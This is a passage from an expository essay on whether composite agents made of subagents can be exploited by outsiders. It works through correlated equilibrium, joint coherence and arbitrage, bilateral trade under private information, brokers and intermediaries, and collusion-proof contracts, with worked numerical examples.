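| Bottom | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The mediator rolls a die to choose among the six outcomes with positive payoffs. If she tells Row to play Bottom, Row knows that she is equally likely to have told Column to play Left or Centre. Row then expects 1.5 from Bottom, 1 from Top and 0.5 from Middle, so it obeys. The same reasoning holds for every other recommendation, and both players expect 1.5. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each of their strategies with probability 1/3 and expect 1.

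Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability. To see one direction, write π(s) for the equilibrium probability of outcome s. The requirement that player i shouldn't want to play k when told to play j is

Σ π(j, s₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(j, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the others' possible moves. The left side is the expected value of the bet that player i accepts for choosing j over k. If every bet has an expected value of at least zero, so does any total the outsider can assemble from them. Now suppose she found stakes that never paid the players anything and cost them money in outcome d. If d had positive probability, the expected total would be negative, which is a contradiction.

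For the other direction, Nau and McCardle use a variant of Farkas' lemma, the result behind duality in linear programming, which states that exactly one of two systems of inequalities has a solution. Here, a solution to one system is a set of stakes that yields a riskless profit from d, and a solution to the other is a correlated equilibrium that gives d positive probability. If no such stakes exist, the equilibrium must exist. The equilibrium's probabilities play the same part as a single person's coherent probabilities in de Finetti's theorem.

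They also prove that every finite game has at least one jointly coherent outcome. Given any set of stakes, a player can treat the stake on j over k as the fraction of strategy j's probability to move to strategy k. If the player repeats this, the probabilities settle where as much flows into each strategy as flows out. With those probabilities, the player breaks even against the outsider on average, whatever the other players do. If all the players use such probabilities, their expected total is zero, so the outsider can't profit in every outcome.

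The earlier argument that S and B are safe from money pumps assumed that they shared a prior, and the pair who disagreed about rain lost money because they did not. Nau and McCardle instead prove that players who give the outsider no riskless profit must act as if they shared a prior, even if they never state or agree on any probabilities.

But a jointly coherent outcome can be bad for everyone. In Nau's example, both players get nothing if they play Top and Left, while six of the nine possible outcomes would give both something. Their outcome is still jointly coherent because it occurs one time in nine in the Nash equilibrium.

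### Why the bets miss gains from cooperation

Each bet compares two strategies of one player while holding the others' moves fixed, so any benefit the player receives from those moves appears in both terms and cancels out. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row gains 3 or 4 if Column cooperates instead of defecting, but neither number affects any bet that Row accepts.

Subtracting 5 from each subagent's payoff whenever the other cooperates leaves the outsider's bets unchanged but makes mutual defection the best outcome for both subagents. Mutual cooperation now gives each −2, mutual defection still gives each 1, and the other two outcomes give both 0. The bets are the same because defecting still earns a subagent 2 more if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects. The outsider therefore can't tell from the bets whether two defectors are missing a joint gain of 4 or have already reached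 their best outcome. Nau (2006), in *Coherent Cooperation*, makes this comparison with slightly different payoffs and calls the second game a "prisoner's non-dilemma".

An outsider who is willing to take risks faces a similar limit. *In Search of Lost Correlation* (Chambers, Cugnon de Sévricourt and Turansick, 2026) models an outsider who knows the payoffs and how often each player takes each action, but not how often particular actions coincide. She sells each player advice about when to change its own action, and the players can transfer money among themselves. The paper proves that the observed frequencies fit some correlated equilibrium if and only if no such scheme gives her a positive expected profit.

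In one of their games, both players get 9 if they play Top and Left, both get 1 if they play Bottom and Middle, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose Row plays Top and Bottom equally often, while Column plays Left a quarter of the time and Middle the rest. Column plays Middle too often, since Row sometimes plays Top. The outsider tells Column to switch to Left whenever it is about to play Middle, and charges 9 each time. She also pays Row 10 whenever it is about to play Bottom, to cover the cases where the switch does harm. Her expected profit is 9 × 3/4 − 10 × 1/2 = 1.75.

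If Row always plays Bottom and Column always plays Middle, however, this outsider can't earn anything. Either player would lose 1 by switching alone, so neither will pay for advice to switch. Each gets 1, though both could get 9. A composite can therefore miss most of its possible gains and still not lose, in expectation, to an outsider who deals with its members separately in this way.

### Adding an enforceable contract

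Nau removes the problem with cooperation by enlarging the game. Each subagent now submits a sealed envelope containing a move and a decision on whether to accept a proposed contract. If both accept, a mediator carries out the contract. If either refuses, both make the moves in their envelopes.

Suppose the contract prescribes mutual cooperation in the original prisoner's dilemma, and both subagents accept it with defection as their fallback. Each subagent gets 3 by signing. If it refused, it would get 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. The bet it accepts for signing instead of refusing and defecting therefore pays it 2, and the outsider has no riskless profit. She also learns that both subagents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, which she could not learn from the original bets.

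A contract can also prescribe a lottery. In one of Nau's examples, Row and Column get 4 and 2 if both cooperate, 1 and 3 if both defect, and 0 and 5 if only Row cooperates. No single outcome is better for both than mutual defection, but a coin flip between mutual cooperation and Row cooperating alone gives them averages of 2 and 3.5. Nau proves that a contract is jointly coherent if it gives every player at least as much as some correlated equilibrium of the original game.

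Players who could sign a contract can still coherently go without one. Nau also proves that every outcome that was jointly coherent in the original game remains so in the enlarged game. If Column refuses the contract, Row gains nothing by accepting it. Both can therefore refuse and defect, and the outsider still earns nothing from them.

Subagents can even sign a bad contract and still be jointly coherent. In the modified game where mutual defection is best, suppose a contract gives each subagent 0.50, and both accept it with cooperation as their fallback. A subagent that refused and defected would get 0, so both sign, although they could have had 1 each without any contract. Wentworth and Lorell argued that subagents should sign contracts that help them both, but an outsider can't use bets of this kind to penalize subagents that fail to do so.

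### Private information

Unlike Row and Column, S and B don't know each other's payoffs. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (Nau, 1992) extends the test to this case. The players still reveal their probabilities and utilities through the bets they accept, but a bet can now depend on a player's type as well as its choice. The standard equilibrium concept for such games is John Harsanyi's Bayesian equilibrium, in which each type of each player does best given a common prior and the other players' strategies. Nau requires that an outsider have no riskless profit, and from this derives a version of Bayesian equilibrium that allows correlated choices.

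If the players can also communicate through a mediator, the corresponding concept is communication equilibrium. Each player privately reports its type to the mediator, who then privately recommends a move to each. The mediator's rule for choosing recommendations is a communication equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by lying, disobeying, or both, as long as the others are honest and obedient. The clerk in the revelation principle does much the same job for S and B, but the clerk carries out the trade, so they decide only whether to take part and what to report.

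S and B pass Nau's test when they use the linear double auction because it is a Bayesian equilibrium. A bet that looks promising for the outsider shows why. B values the item at 0.60 but bids 0.48, so it accepts a bet on the difference between what it earns by bidding 0.48 and what it would earn by bidding 0.60. If S values the item at 0.50 and asks 0.58, no trade occurs, but a bid of 0.60 would have bought the item for about 0.59, a gain of about 0.008 for B. B pays the outsider that amount per unit staked.

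But the outsider has to place the bet without knowing S's value. In 35 percent of cases, S asks no more than 0.48, and bidding low saves B about 0.058, which the outsider pays. In another 17.5 percent, S's ask lies between the two possible bids, and the outsider collects about 0.029 on average. Overall, the outsider expects to lose about 0.015.

The outsider can't make a riskless profit from the trades that the second best leaves out, even by combining bets. Every bet that S or B accepts in equilibrium has an expected value of at least zero for whoever accepts it under the common prior, so the combined expected value for S and B is also at least zero. If their combined payoff is never positive, it must be zero for almost every pair of values.

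Procedures much worse than the second best can also be jointly coherent. For example, the double auction has an equilibrium in which S always asks 1 and B always bids 0. Because this is an equilibrium, the outsider again has no riskless profit, but S and B lose their whole possible gain of 1/6, compared with 5/192 under the second best.

An honest agent can be easier to exploit than one that misreports. Under the patched procedure from the last section, S, whose value is 0.50, expects about 0.026 more if it claims 0.65 than if it reports honestly. If S reports honestly anyway, then on Nau and McCardle's reading of choice it must accept a bet on the difference between the two payoffs, on which it expects to lose about 0.026. If S also bets on B's value at odds it considers fair, the outsider can cancel all the risk in the first bet and collect about 0.026 per unit staked, whatever B's value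 is. S loses money by acting in the way that would help the pair, as cooperators do in the prisoner's dilemma.

The binding contract that S and B could sign before learning their values avoids this, because they do best under it by being honest. But that contract does no better than the second best on the test either.

### When inefficiency is a riskless profit

In 2011, Nau described Pareto efficiency as a form of no-arbitrage, the absence of riskless profits. On his account, a Pareto-inefficient allocation offers someone a riskless profit if everyone knows about the inefficiency and trading on it costs little. This seems to conflict with his own result for the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone knows that mutual defection is inefficient, yet the outsider earns nothing from it.

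The two claims assume the outsider can make different transactions. In the test for joint coherence, each player accepts bets separately, and the outsider can't make one player's move depend on the other's. If she could enforce a contract, she could sell mutual cooperation to Row and Column. Each would pay up to 2, so she could collect almost 4, minus the cost of enforcement. Nau's condition that trading costs little must therefore cover the cost of binding both parties. Her profit would be a captured gain, like a broker's.

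Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, state precisely how efficiency relates to arbitrage in an exchange economy. Each agent announces some trades it would accept. An arbitrage opportunity is a series of such trades that leaves the agents with less money in total and no more of any other good. No such series exists if and only if some set of prices makes the current allocation look like a competitive equilibrium. They equate this condition with Pareto optimality, but only as far as the announced preferences reveal it.

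That qualification determines whether an outsider can exploit S and B. If S announced that it would sell for 0.50 and B that it would pay 0.60, an outsider could buy from S, sell to B and keep 0.10. In the double auction they announce 0.58 and 0.48 instead. According to these announcements, S would keep the item and B would not buy it at any price in between, so the allocation looks efficient. Because S asks for more than B offers, they don't trade, and an outsider can't profit by buying from S and selling to B.

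The common prior doesn't make the missed gain public knowledge either. Under the second best, S and B fail to trade in 23 of 32 cases, and in 7 of those 23, B values the item more than S does. An outsider who sees them fail to trade knows only that there is about a 30 percent chance of a missed gain. She might still try to profit on average as a broker, but she can't make a riskless profit.

If S and B made their offers public, an outsider could infer both values and Nau's condition would hold. But they would then make different offers, as they would if they expected to reopen the deal themselves.

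### Risk aversion

The results so far assume that money is equally valuable to a player in every outcome. Nau's *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games* drops this assumption, and its result sounds more favourable to efficiency. When risk-averse players give an outsider no arbitrage opportunity, their expected payoffs in equilibrium are Pareto efficient. Ordinary equilibria in which players randomise over all their strategies generally lack this property.

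An outsider can exploit the group through insurance. Suppose Row and Column play matching pennies, where Row wins 1 from Column if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Each shows heads half the time, and each values an extra penny twice as much after a loss as after a win. An outsider buys and sells small tickets that each pay one penny if the coins match.

Row will sell such a ticket for anything above 1/3 of a penny, because Row has to pay out only when it has won. Column will buy one for anything below 2/3, because the ticket pays when Column has lost. The outsider can buy from Row at 0.40 of a penny, sell to Column at 0.60, and keep 0.20 whatever the coins show. She profits because Row and Column have not insured each other. Nau observes that risk-averse players would rather not play this game, and would use side bets with each other to cancel their payoffs.

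Nau calls the numbers 1/3 and 2/3 risk-neutral probabilities. Each is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the value of an extra penny in that outcome, rescaled so that the two sum to one. The players' risk-neutral probabilities must agree to rule out arbitrage, even if their actual beliefs differ. When they agree, no small trade of money in one outcome for money in the other can make both players better off.

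The efficiency in this result must therefore concern how the players share risk, not whether they choose the best joint moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each risk-averse subagent still earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is worse for both than mutual cooperation, but it involves no risk, so they have nothing to insure. Nau proves that every outcome that is jointly coherent among risk-neutral players remains so among risk-averse players with the same monetary payoffs, so in one respect risk aversion makes the test more lenient.

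S and B are risk-neutral in the running example, so the result gives them no reason to depart from the second best. Garratt and Pycia found that enough risk aversion can make efficient trade possible, but this depends on how the parties value the item and money, not on an outsider's bets. If S and B were risk-averse, they might want to insure each other against unlucky values. But the payouts would have to depend on the values they reported, so each would again have a reason to lie.

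## What a broker between the subagents can earn

Unlike Nau and McCardle's bettor, a broker can make one subagent's side of a deal depend on the other's. Wentworth and Lorell had such a broker in mind when they asked economists why they aren't rich yet. Most economists deny that a real market behaves like a "representative agent" with a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if those economists are right, someone could get rich by arranging the missing contracts for a share of the gains. They expect most of the work to be designing and marketing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people.

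The pizza contract fits this description. Over 100 evenings, it raised John's and David's utilities by 20 each. If each man valued a unit of utility at a dollar, a broker could charge each of them almost $20 for drawing up the contract without leaving either worse off. This is a captured gain, as this report uses the term. The broker doesn't need to know how much John dislikes anchovy, because the contract suits both men however much he dislikes it.

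### Whether markets turn down free money

Wentworth changed his mind about subagents after a discussion with a colleague, who later published a stylised version of it. The colleague illustrated Wentworth's position with a made-up market of two traders, Alice and Bob, who receive two offers. In the first, Alice would lose 1 pepper and Bob would gain 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice would gain 3 peppers and Bob would lose 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would have given Alice 2 more peppers and left Bob with the same number of mushrooms.

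The colleague replied that sensible traders would accept both offers. Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them 1 pepper better off. Wentworth pointed out that this requires side payments at something other than the market price. The colleague thought that traders would try hard to establish such payments, and could sometimes manage without them. For example, suppose Alice and Bob know that the market will receive one of two equally likely offers. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. They would both agree beforehand to accept whichever offer came.

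Wentworth still doubted that organs would start making side payments to each other. The colleague agreed that many existing systems are even worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps. One reader added that in a real mind, two very different subagents might have to trade through a chain of intermediaries, each of which must find its own step worthwhile.

A broker could profit from Alice and Bob by accepting both offers for them and keeping most of the 2 peppers. But this works only because everyone can see what each offer is worth to each trader. If Alice alone knew how much she wanted peppers, she could claim that she needed more in return for her half of the deal. S and B have this problem, and what a broker can earn from them depends on what they would do without her and on when she arrives.

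### A broker who controls all trade

Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a broker who can take money from the parties or give it to them, but can't keep the item. Suppose S and B can trade only through her, and she knows only that S's value c and B's value v are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After the information rents, a sale leaves (2v − 1) − 2c = 2(v − c) − 1. Without a broker, S and B can include sales for which this is negative, as long as other sales make up the shortfall. A broker who wants profit leaves those sales out, so she arranges a sale only if v − c is at least 1/2.

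The broker can offer S a price of v − 1/2 and charge B a price of c + 1/2, where v is the value B reports and c is the value S reports. Neither subagent can improve its own price by lying, since that price depends only on the other's report. If S's value is 0.20 and B's is 0.80, S receives 0.30, B pays 0.70, and the broker keeps 0.40. S and B each gain 0.10. With values of 0.50 and 0.60, S would receive 0.10 and B would pay 1.00, so there is no sale.

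On average, the broker earns 1/24 (about 0.042), and S and B together gain another 1/24. The total gain is 1/12, half of the first-best gain. S and B trade in only one case in eight.

She could also post two fixed prices without asking for reports. Her best choice is to offer S 1/3 and charge B 2/3, which earns her 1/27 and leaves the subagents 1/27. Both amounts are slightly lower than when she uses reports.

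*Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a profit-maximising broker always preserves at least half of the first-best gain when the buyer's and seller's values are uniformly distributed, even over different ranges. For other distributions, she may preserve almost none of it. In the paper's example, doubling the price halves the chance that the buyer accepts. Every price then brings in the same revenue on average, but each sale requires a payment to the seller, so the broker wants to sell as rarely as possible. The loss can be this severe even when the buyer and seller have identical distributions, or when everyone knows the seller's value.

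If S and B have no other way to trade, the broker's 1/24 is a captured gain, because they would have gained nothing without her. If she has taken over a channel where they used to run the double auction, it is an expected loss. Their joint gain falls from 9/64 to 1/24, a loss of about 0.099. The broker receives less than half of this, and the rest is lost because she prevents some sales.

### Competing with the double auction

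Most brokers can't stop their clients from dealing with each other directly. Suppose S and B already use the second best, and a broker who knows no more than they do proposes her own procedure. Each knows their own value and may refuse. How much can the broker earn without making them worse off?

The answer follows from two of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorems. With a broker, the average that must be non-negative under the budget condition has to cover both her expected profit and the gains of the two types with the least to gain. So if she doesn't run at a loss, her procedure must meet the same condition that S and B faced on their own. The largest expected joint gain under that condition is 9/64, so if the broker earns an expected profit of p, S and B are left with at most 9/64 − p.

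In fact she leaves them with less than that, because she can earn a profit only by dropping some of their trades. If she arranges a sale whenever v − c is at least k, with k between 1/4 and 1/2, the most she can earn and what remains for the subagents are:

Broker: (1 − k)²(4k − 1)/6

Subagents: (1 − k)³/3

At k = 1/4, the broker earns 0 and the subagents get 9/64. To earn 0.01, she must raise k to about 0.279, which leaves the subagents with 0.125, almost 0.016 less than before.

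This would be an expected loss, but S and B can avoid it by refusing. A seller with value c expects (3/4 − c)²/2 from the second best and (1 − k − c)²/2 from the broker's procedure, so every seller who might have traded does worse, and the same holds for buyers. Other procedures might favour some types over others, but none that earns the broker a profit can give S and B as much on average as the second best, so they do better to agree to refuse such brokers.

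S and B lose 5/192 on average compared with the first best, but a broker who faces the same incentive constraints can't recover any of it. This is a problem for the claim that a third party can always collect part of an unrealised gain. An economist who believes that a market has no representative agent may therefore have no way to profit from that.

The broker can do better if S and B's bargaining is not incentive-efficient. If they are in the equilibrium where they never trade, she can earn 1/24 while leaving every type at least as well off. If they trade at a fixed price of 1/2, their joint gain is 0.125. She could take over with a cutoff of 0.279, keep about 0.01, and leave S and B as well off on average as before. This is a captured gain if we judge it before they learn their values. Once they know their values, sellers with values between about 0.05 and 0.39 would lose from the change,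 as would buyers with values between about 0.61 and 0.95, so she might still fail to get their consent.

### A broker who arrives after the auction fails

Suppose instead that S and B have played the linear double auction without expecting anyone to intervene. S asked 0.58 and B bid 0.48. A broker then sees both offers and reverses the two bidding formulas to find that S values the item at 0.50 and B values it at 0.60. She buys the item from S for slightly more than 0.50 and sells it to B for slightly less than 0.60.

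She finds a missed gain like this in 7 out of 32 auctions, averaging about 0.12. If she takes all of it, her expected profit per auction is 5/192, or about 0.026. She can't take more, because S and B have already kept the gains from the larger trades and will refuse any price that leaves them worse off. Her profit is a captured gain, since neither subagent does worse than if she had stayed away. Here an outsider who starts out uninformed profits from the subagents' inefficiency, although she becomes informed by reading their bids.

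The broker's profit depends on the subagents not expecting her. Suppose S values the item at 0.50 and expects the broker to come after any failed auction, infer both subagents' values from the ask and the bid, and pay S its inferred value if B's is higher. B still bids by the old formula. If S asks 0.58 as before, its expected gain is about 0.031, all of it from the auction, because the broker pays only what the item is worth to S. If S asks 0.75, the broker infers that its value is 0.75. S then never sells in the auction, but it sells to the broker for 0.75 whenever B's value is above that. This happens a quarter of the time and earns S 0.25 each time, so its expected gain doubles to 0.0625.

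When B's value is 0.60, the higher ask also loses the broker the trade, because she infers that S values the item more than B does and leaves. B likewise has a reason to bid lower, so the broker would have to change her method, and S and B would then change their bids again.

Whatever equilibrium they reach, S and B now choose their bids with the broker in mind, so her visits are part of the procedure. The revelation principle and the bound from the previous case therefore apply to the auction and the visits together. If she still earns p on average, S and B get at most 9/64 − p. Her visits harmed nobody when they were a surprise, but they cause an expected loss once S and B anticipate them. A broker can therefore collect the missed gains as long as each pair she visits believes nobody will come.

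Even a broker who wants nothing for herself can do harm in this way. Eilat and Pauzner (2021), in *Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary*, study an intermediary that aims only to maximise the parties' joint gain. After hearing from both, it decides whether they trade and at what price. Unlike the referee in earlier sections, it can't commit to block a sale it believes is worthwhile. But the second best depends on blocking such sales, because S would otherwise exaggerate.

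The intermediary can avoid this problem by learning less. In the running example, its best method is to ask each subagent only whether its value is above or below 1/2. If both say "below", their average values are equal, so the intermediary expects no gain from a sale and is willing to refuse one. This gives the same result as a fixed price of 1/2, a joint gain of 1/8 instead of 9/64. S and B therefore lose 11 percent of the possible joint gain by giving up the power to refuse a sale.

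Eilat and Pauzner also describe a remedy. A machine could collect the offers, compute the result of the double auction, and report to the intermediary only whether to trade and, if so, at what price. If the machine reports "no trade", the intermediary knows that a sale would probably be a mistake, so it follows the recommendation. This restores the second best in the uniform case.

S and B might try to protect themselves with a contract under which they pay a large penalty to a third party if they reopen a failed deal. Cramton and Palfrey (1990), in *Ratifiable Mechanisms*, point out a weakness in this idea. After the auction fails with values of 0.50 and 0.60, the penalty would stop S and B from trading, so the third party wouldn't receive it. She does better by cancelling the contract for a small fee. If S and B foresee this, they expect her to act as a broker, and the penalty no longer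 protects their original bids.

### Voting on a broker's proposal

Once S and B know their values, they may judge a proposal differently than they would have before. Holmstrom and Myerson call a decision rule durable if the parties would not vote unanimously to replace it. Some incentive-efficient rules are durable, but Holmstrom and Myerson give an example of one that isn't, because everyone rejects it.

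Suppose a broker offers, for a negligible fee, to replace the linear double auction with a sale at a fixed price of 1/2 if both subagents vote for the change. If the seller's value is 0.45 and the buyer's is 0.55, they would miss a trade in the auction that they would make at the fixed price, so one might expect them to accept.

S's vote matters only if B votes yes, so S should consider which buyers would. Suppose every buyer above 1/2 would. A seller with a value of 0.45 then gains 0.05 at the fixed price, but expects 0.09 from the auction against the same buyers, because the auction price rises with B's value. Only sellers with values below 1/4 prefer the fixed price. By the same reasoning, only buyers above 3/4 prefer it. Against those buyers the auction is even more attractive to sellers, so only sellers below 1/8 would vote for the fixed price. The range halves at each step until nobody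 votes yes, so S and B keep the auction.

The calculation assumes that S and B bid as usual after a failed vote. Cramton and Palfrey study what happens if the players learn something from a refusal. In one of their examples, several firms consider forming a cartel in which only the firm with the lowest cost will produce. Low-cost firms have the least to gain from joining. If a firm refuses, the others may infer that its costs are low, expect it to produce a lot, and cut their own output. This makes refusing more profitable, so the cartel can fail even if every firm would have joined had refusals revealed nothing.

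S may be in a similar position. Sellers with high values tend to gain least from a broker, so B might take a refusal as a sign that S's value is high. B would then expect higher asks and raise its bid in the auction. That would benefit S, which gives S more reason to refuse the broker's offer.

In another of Cramton and Palfrey's examples, the effect is the opposite. A buyer and a seller who reject a proposal can, if both agree, go to a costly arbitrator, who will verify both values and split any gain equally. The buyer is less willing to pay for arbitration if the seller seems to have a high value. This makes rejecting a proposal less attractive, so the parties will accept proposals they would otherwise have rejected.

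Choosing a broker can also reveal private information. In *Interim third-party selection in bargaining*, Kim (2017) considers two disputants who each know privately whether they are strong or weak, and who must choose a third party to help them avoid a conflict. For a class of such problems, they choose the third party that is best for the strong type and worst for the weak type, because neither wants to seem weak. In an earlier version of this research, *Endogenous Choice of a Mediator*, Kim (2014) looks for a mediator who would survive a vote against any alternative, and attributes the inefficiency of the choice to the information it reveals. *Toward an Understanding of Optimal Mediation Choice* (Kim and Lim, 2026) studies the question in the laboratory, in a setting where theory predicts that an informed party won't choose the mediator who makes peace most likely.

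S and B each look weak if they seem eager to trade. Even when one of two brokers would help them more on average, S may avoid proposing her if that suggests S's value is low. A composite may therefore end up with a broker who suits the members least eager to trade.

### Arriving before the values are known

All these difficulties arise because the broker meets S and B after they have learned their values. The broker's chance to earn a fee therefore depends on when the parties commit, which is the question Crawford raises. Before they know their values, S and B both prefer a binding contract that always reaches the first best over the second-best outcome. If they can't enforce that contract themselves, they would pay a broker up to 5/192 in total to enforce it.

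The broker needs no private information, and she can earn her fee even though S and B expect her. Neither is worse off on average, so her fee is a captured gain. At this stage, Wentworth and Lorell's claim about third parties is correct. But she is selling enforcement, so she must hold S and B to the contract even when one of them would rather withdraw.

### Better information or a subsidy

A broker who knows more than the common prior doesn't have to pay for all the information she uses. The next table shows what she can earn in the running example if she controls all trade and makes final offers to S and B.

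| What the broker knows | Broker's expected profit | Subagents' expected joint gain | Share of the first best realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the common prior | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/2 |
| S's value | 1/12 | 1/24, all of it B's | 3/4 |
| Both values | 1/6 | 0 | All |

If she knows S's value c, she pays S exactly c and charges B (1 + c)/2. Her profit doubles, but S and B together still get as much as before because more trades take place. If she knows both values, she achieves the first best by arranging every worthwhile trade, but she keeps the whole gain and the composite gets none of it.

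A fully informed broker can also profit from subagents who are free to use the double auction. She waits until it fails and then trades at their true values, earning 5/192 on average. S has no reason to raise its ask when it expects her, because she doesn't use the ask to set her price. So, unlike the broker who reads the bids, she still makes this gain when the subagents expect her. But she profits from knowledge that S and B lack, which Gustafsson's test for money pumps doesn't allow. S and B might want to deal with her if competition with other informed brokers forced her to share the gain.

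A subsidy works in the opposite direction, since the outsider pays for the subagents to trade more. Eilat and Pauzner calculate that an expected subsidy of 1/27, or about 0.037, lowers the second-best cutoff in the running example from 0.25 to about 0.17 and adds about 0.013 to the gains from trade. With their benevolent intermediary, the same subsidy adds at least 0.023, because the intermediary can then ask for more precise reports without refusing so many good trades. In both cases, the outsider spends more than the additional trades are worth.

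She can't recover the subsidy by charging S and B for the improvement. If her fees covered it, the fees and subsidy together would amount to a procedure without a subsidy, under which S and B can't get more than 9/64. A sponsor who wants S and B to reach the first best after they have learned their values must therefore pay the whole subsidy of 1/6 herself.

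## Outsiders who play the subagents against each other

A broker earns her fee by bringing S and B together, but an outsider can also profit by keeping subagents apart. For example, a seller can let two departments of one firm bid against each other. Suppose a composite contains two buyers, each of whom could use an item that is worth nothing to its seller. Each buyer privately knows its own value, and the seller knows only that both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

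If the two buyers were a single agent, it would know both values and give the item to the buyer with the higher one. The higher value is below p with probability p², so a price of p would earn the seller p(1 − p²) on average. Her best price would be about 0.577, which would earn her an average of 0.385.

If the buyers bid separately, the seller can hold an auction with a minimum price of 1/2, in which the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid or 1/2, whichever is greater. Each buyer does best by bidding its value. Both values exceed 1/2 a quarter of the time, and the price then averages 2/3. Half the time only one value exceeds 1/2, and that buyer pays 1/2. The seller therefore earns an average of 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 (about 0.417), and no other auction earns her more.

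| Seller's rules | Buyers | Seller's expected revenue | Buyers' expected joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.577 | United | 0.385 | 0.153 |
| Auction with a minimum price of 1/2 | United | 0.375 | 0.208 |
| Auction with a minimum price of 1/2 | Separate | 0.417 | 0.167 |

With the auction rules fixed, separate buyers lose 1/24, or about 0.042, compared with a united pair, and the seller gains that amount. But if the seller knew that the buyers were united, she would raise her minimum price to 0.577, and they would then gain less than separate buyers do in the auction. She earns 0.032 more from separate buyers than from a united pair facing that higher minimum, so her extra earnings don't have to come at the buyers' expense. She can set a lower minimum price for separate buyers because their competition pushes up the price, so she also sells more often.

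### Two buyers who collude

The buyers can try to recover the 1/24 by colluding. Before the auction, each submits a sealed offer for the right to bid alone. The buyer who offers more pays that amount to the other, who stays out of the auction. If their values are 0.80 and 0.60, their equilibrium offers are about 0.049 and 0.008. The first buyer pays the second 0.049, buys the item for 0.50, and gains about 0.25. Without the deal, the first buyer would have paid 0.60 and gained 0.20, and the second would have gained nothing.

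The higher-value buyer always makes the higher offer, so the item goes to the same buyer as before. Every type of buyer expects to gain 1/48 more than in the auction, and the seller's revenue falls to 0.375. Private information doesn't get in the way here, although it prevented S and B from making every worthwhile trade. The difference is that S owned the item from the start, whereas neither buyer owns the right to bid alone. The buyers are in a similar position to S and B when each owned half the item.

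### A contract that withstands collusion

The seller can respond by designing the payments so that the agents together owe her the same amount whatever they report. Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, call this "selling the firm" to the group and show how it lets her earn as much from colluding agents as from separate ones.

The contract could have both buyers report their values and give the item to the buyer with the higher report if that report is at least 1/2. Let m(v) be what a buyer with value v would have paid on average in the auction, which is (v² + 1/4)/2 if v is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Each buyer pays a fixed 5/24, plus m of its own report, minus m of the other's report. The m terms cancel when the two payments are added, so the seller always collects 5/12.

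On average, the amount a buyer receives for the other's report equals the fixed payment. Each buyer therefore expects to pay the same as in the auction, so it has the same reasons to take part and report honestly. If the values are 0.80 and 0.60, the first buyer pays about 0.348 and gets the item, and the second pays about 0.068 and gets nothing. If both values are below 1/2, each buyer pays 0.208 and the seller keeps the item.

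The buyers would like to change this last case. If they agreed to exaggerate their reports, one of them could always have the item. It is worth 2/3 on average to the buyer with the higher value, so they would have 1/4 left after paying the seller. But they can't see each other's values either, and getting each other to report honestly would take information rents of 1/3, which is 1/12 more than they would have. Under the seller's own plan, the item is worth 7/12 to them on average, and they have 1/6 left after paying her, which exactly covers the rents that plan requires. Che and Kim compare the 1/12 shortfall to the one in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, except that here the seller has created it on purpose.

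The buyers follow the seller's plan because of the shortfall, but it doesn't affect her revenue. If they had found a way to share their values after signing, they would have gained 1/4 instead of 1/6, and she would still have collected 5/12. She can collect that much because they signed separately, when each knew only its own value. A pair that shared their values before signing would refuse the contract whenever both values were below 5/12.

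### When the contract works

*Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) introduced the framework that Che and Kim build on. In its model, two agents, each with two possible types, can make a binding side agreement, but neither can see the other's type. Che and Kim report its main result, which is that the party who sets the rules can prevent collusion at no cost if the types are uncorrelated. Che and Kim's own version covers any number of agents, and types may be continuous or have several dimensions.

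The result for two agents changes when their types are correlated. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) studies agents with positively correlated types who share a public good. The designer could use the correlation to reach the first best if the agents didn't collude, but her best mechanism departs from the first best when they do.

With three or more agents, Che and Kim find that the designer can almost always overcome collusion again (with exactly three, at least one must have more than two possible types). They explain this by comparing the number of payments the designer chooses with the number of equations those payments must satisfy. With two agents of two types each, there are 8 payments and 12 equations. Adding a third agent with three types raises these to 36 payments and only 29 equations. The designer can then usually reach the first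 best and keep the whole gain. Correlation can therefore help a composite's subagents trade efficiently among themselves, but it can also let an outsider who sets the rules take the whole gain.

The contract works only if the agents are risk-neutral and able to pay, since a buyer may owe 0.208 and receive nothing. They must also agree with the seller about the distribution of values. But borrowing from outside doesn't help the colluders, as long as their side payments balance on average. The seller also doesn't need to know everyone in the group. In many settings with uncorrelated types, she only has to identify two members and make them responsible for any shortfall in what the others pay.

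The contract also depends on timing, as Che and Kim acknowledge. In their example, a buyer needs a job done by one of two suppliers, whose costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An ordinary auction costs the buyer 2/3 on average, or 1 if the suppliers collude. The buyer can instead pay a fixed 2/3 to the losing supplier, who must hire the winner at the price the winner bid. The buyer then pays 2/3 even if the suppliers collude after signing. But if the suppliers talk before signing, they may both refuse the job whenever their costs exceed 2/3.

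Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari (2014), in *Weak Ex Ante Collusion and Design of Supervisory Institutions*, survey what happens when agents can also collude on whether to take part. In auctions with two possible types, Dequiedt found that bidders can collude efficiently and deprive the seller of her best revenue, assuming they can commit to how they will act if their own negotiations fail. Pavlov studied continuous types without such commitments and found that the seller can still get her best revenue. Colluding on participation therefore doesn't always deprive her of it, because the bidders still have to agree on when to stay away without seeing each other's values.

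Mookherjee and colleagues model an employer who relies on a supervisor's reports about a worker's costs. The more the supervisor cares about the worker, the worse the employer does. Subagents with some concern for each other may likewise be harder for an outsider to play against one another.

### How a ring comes to overbid

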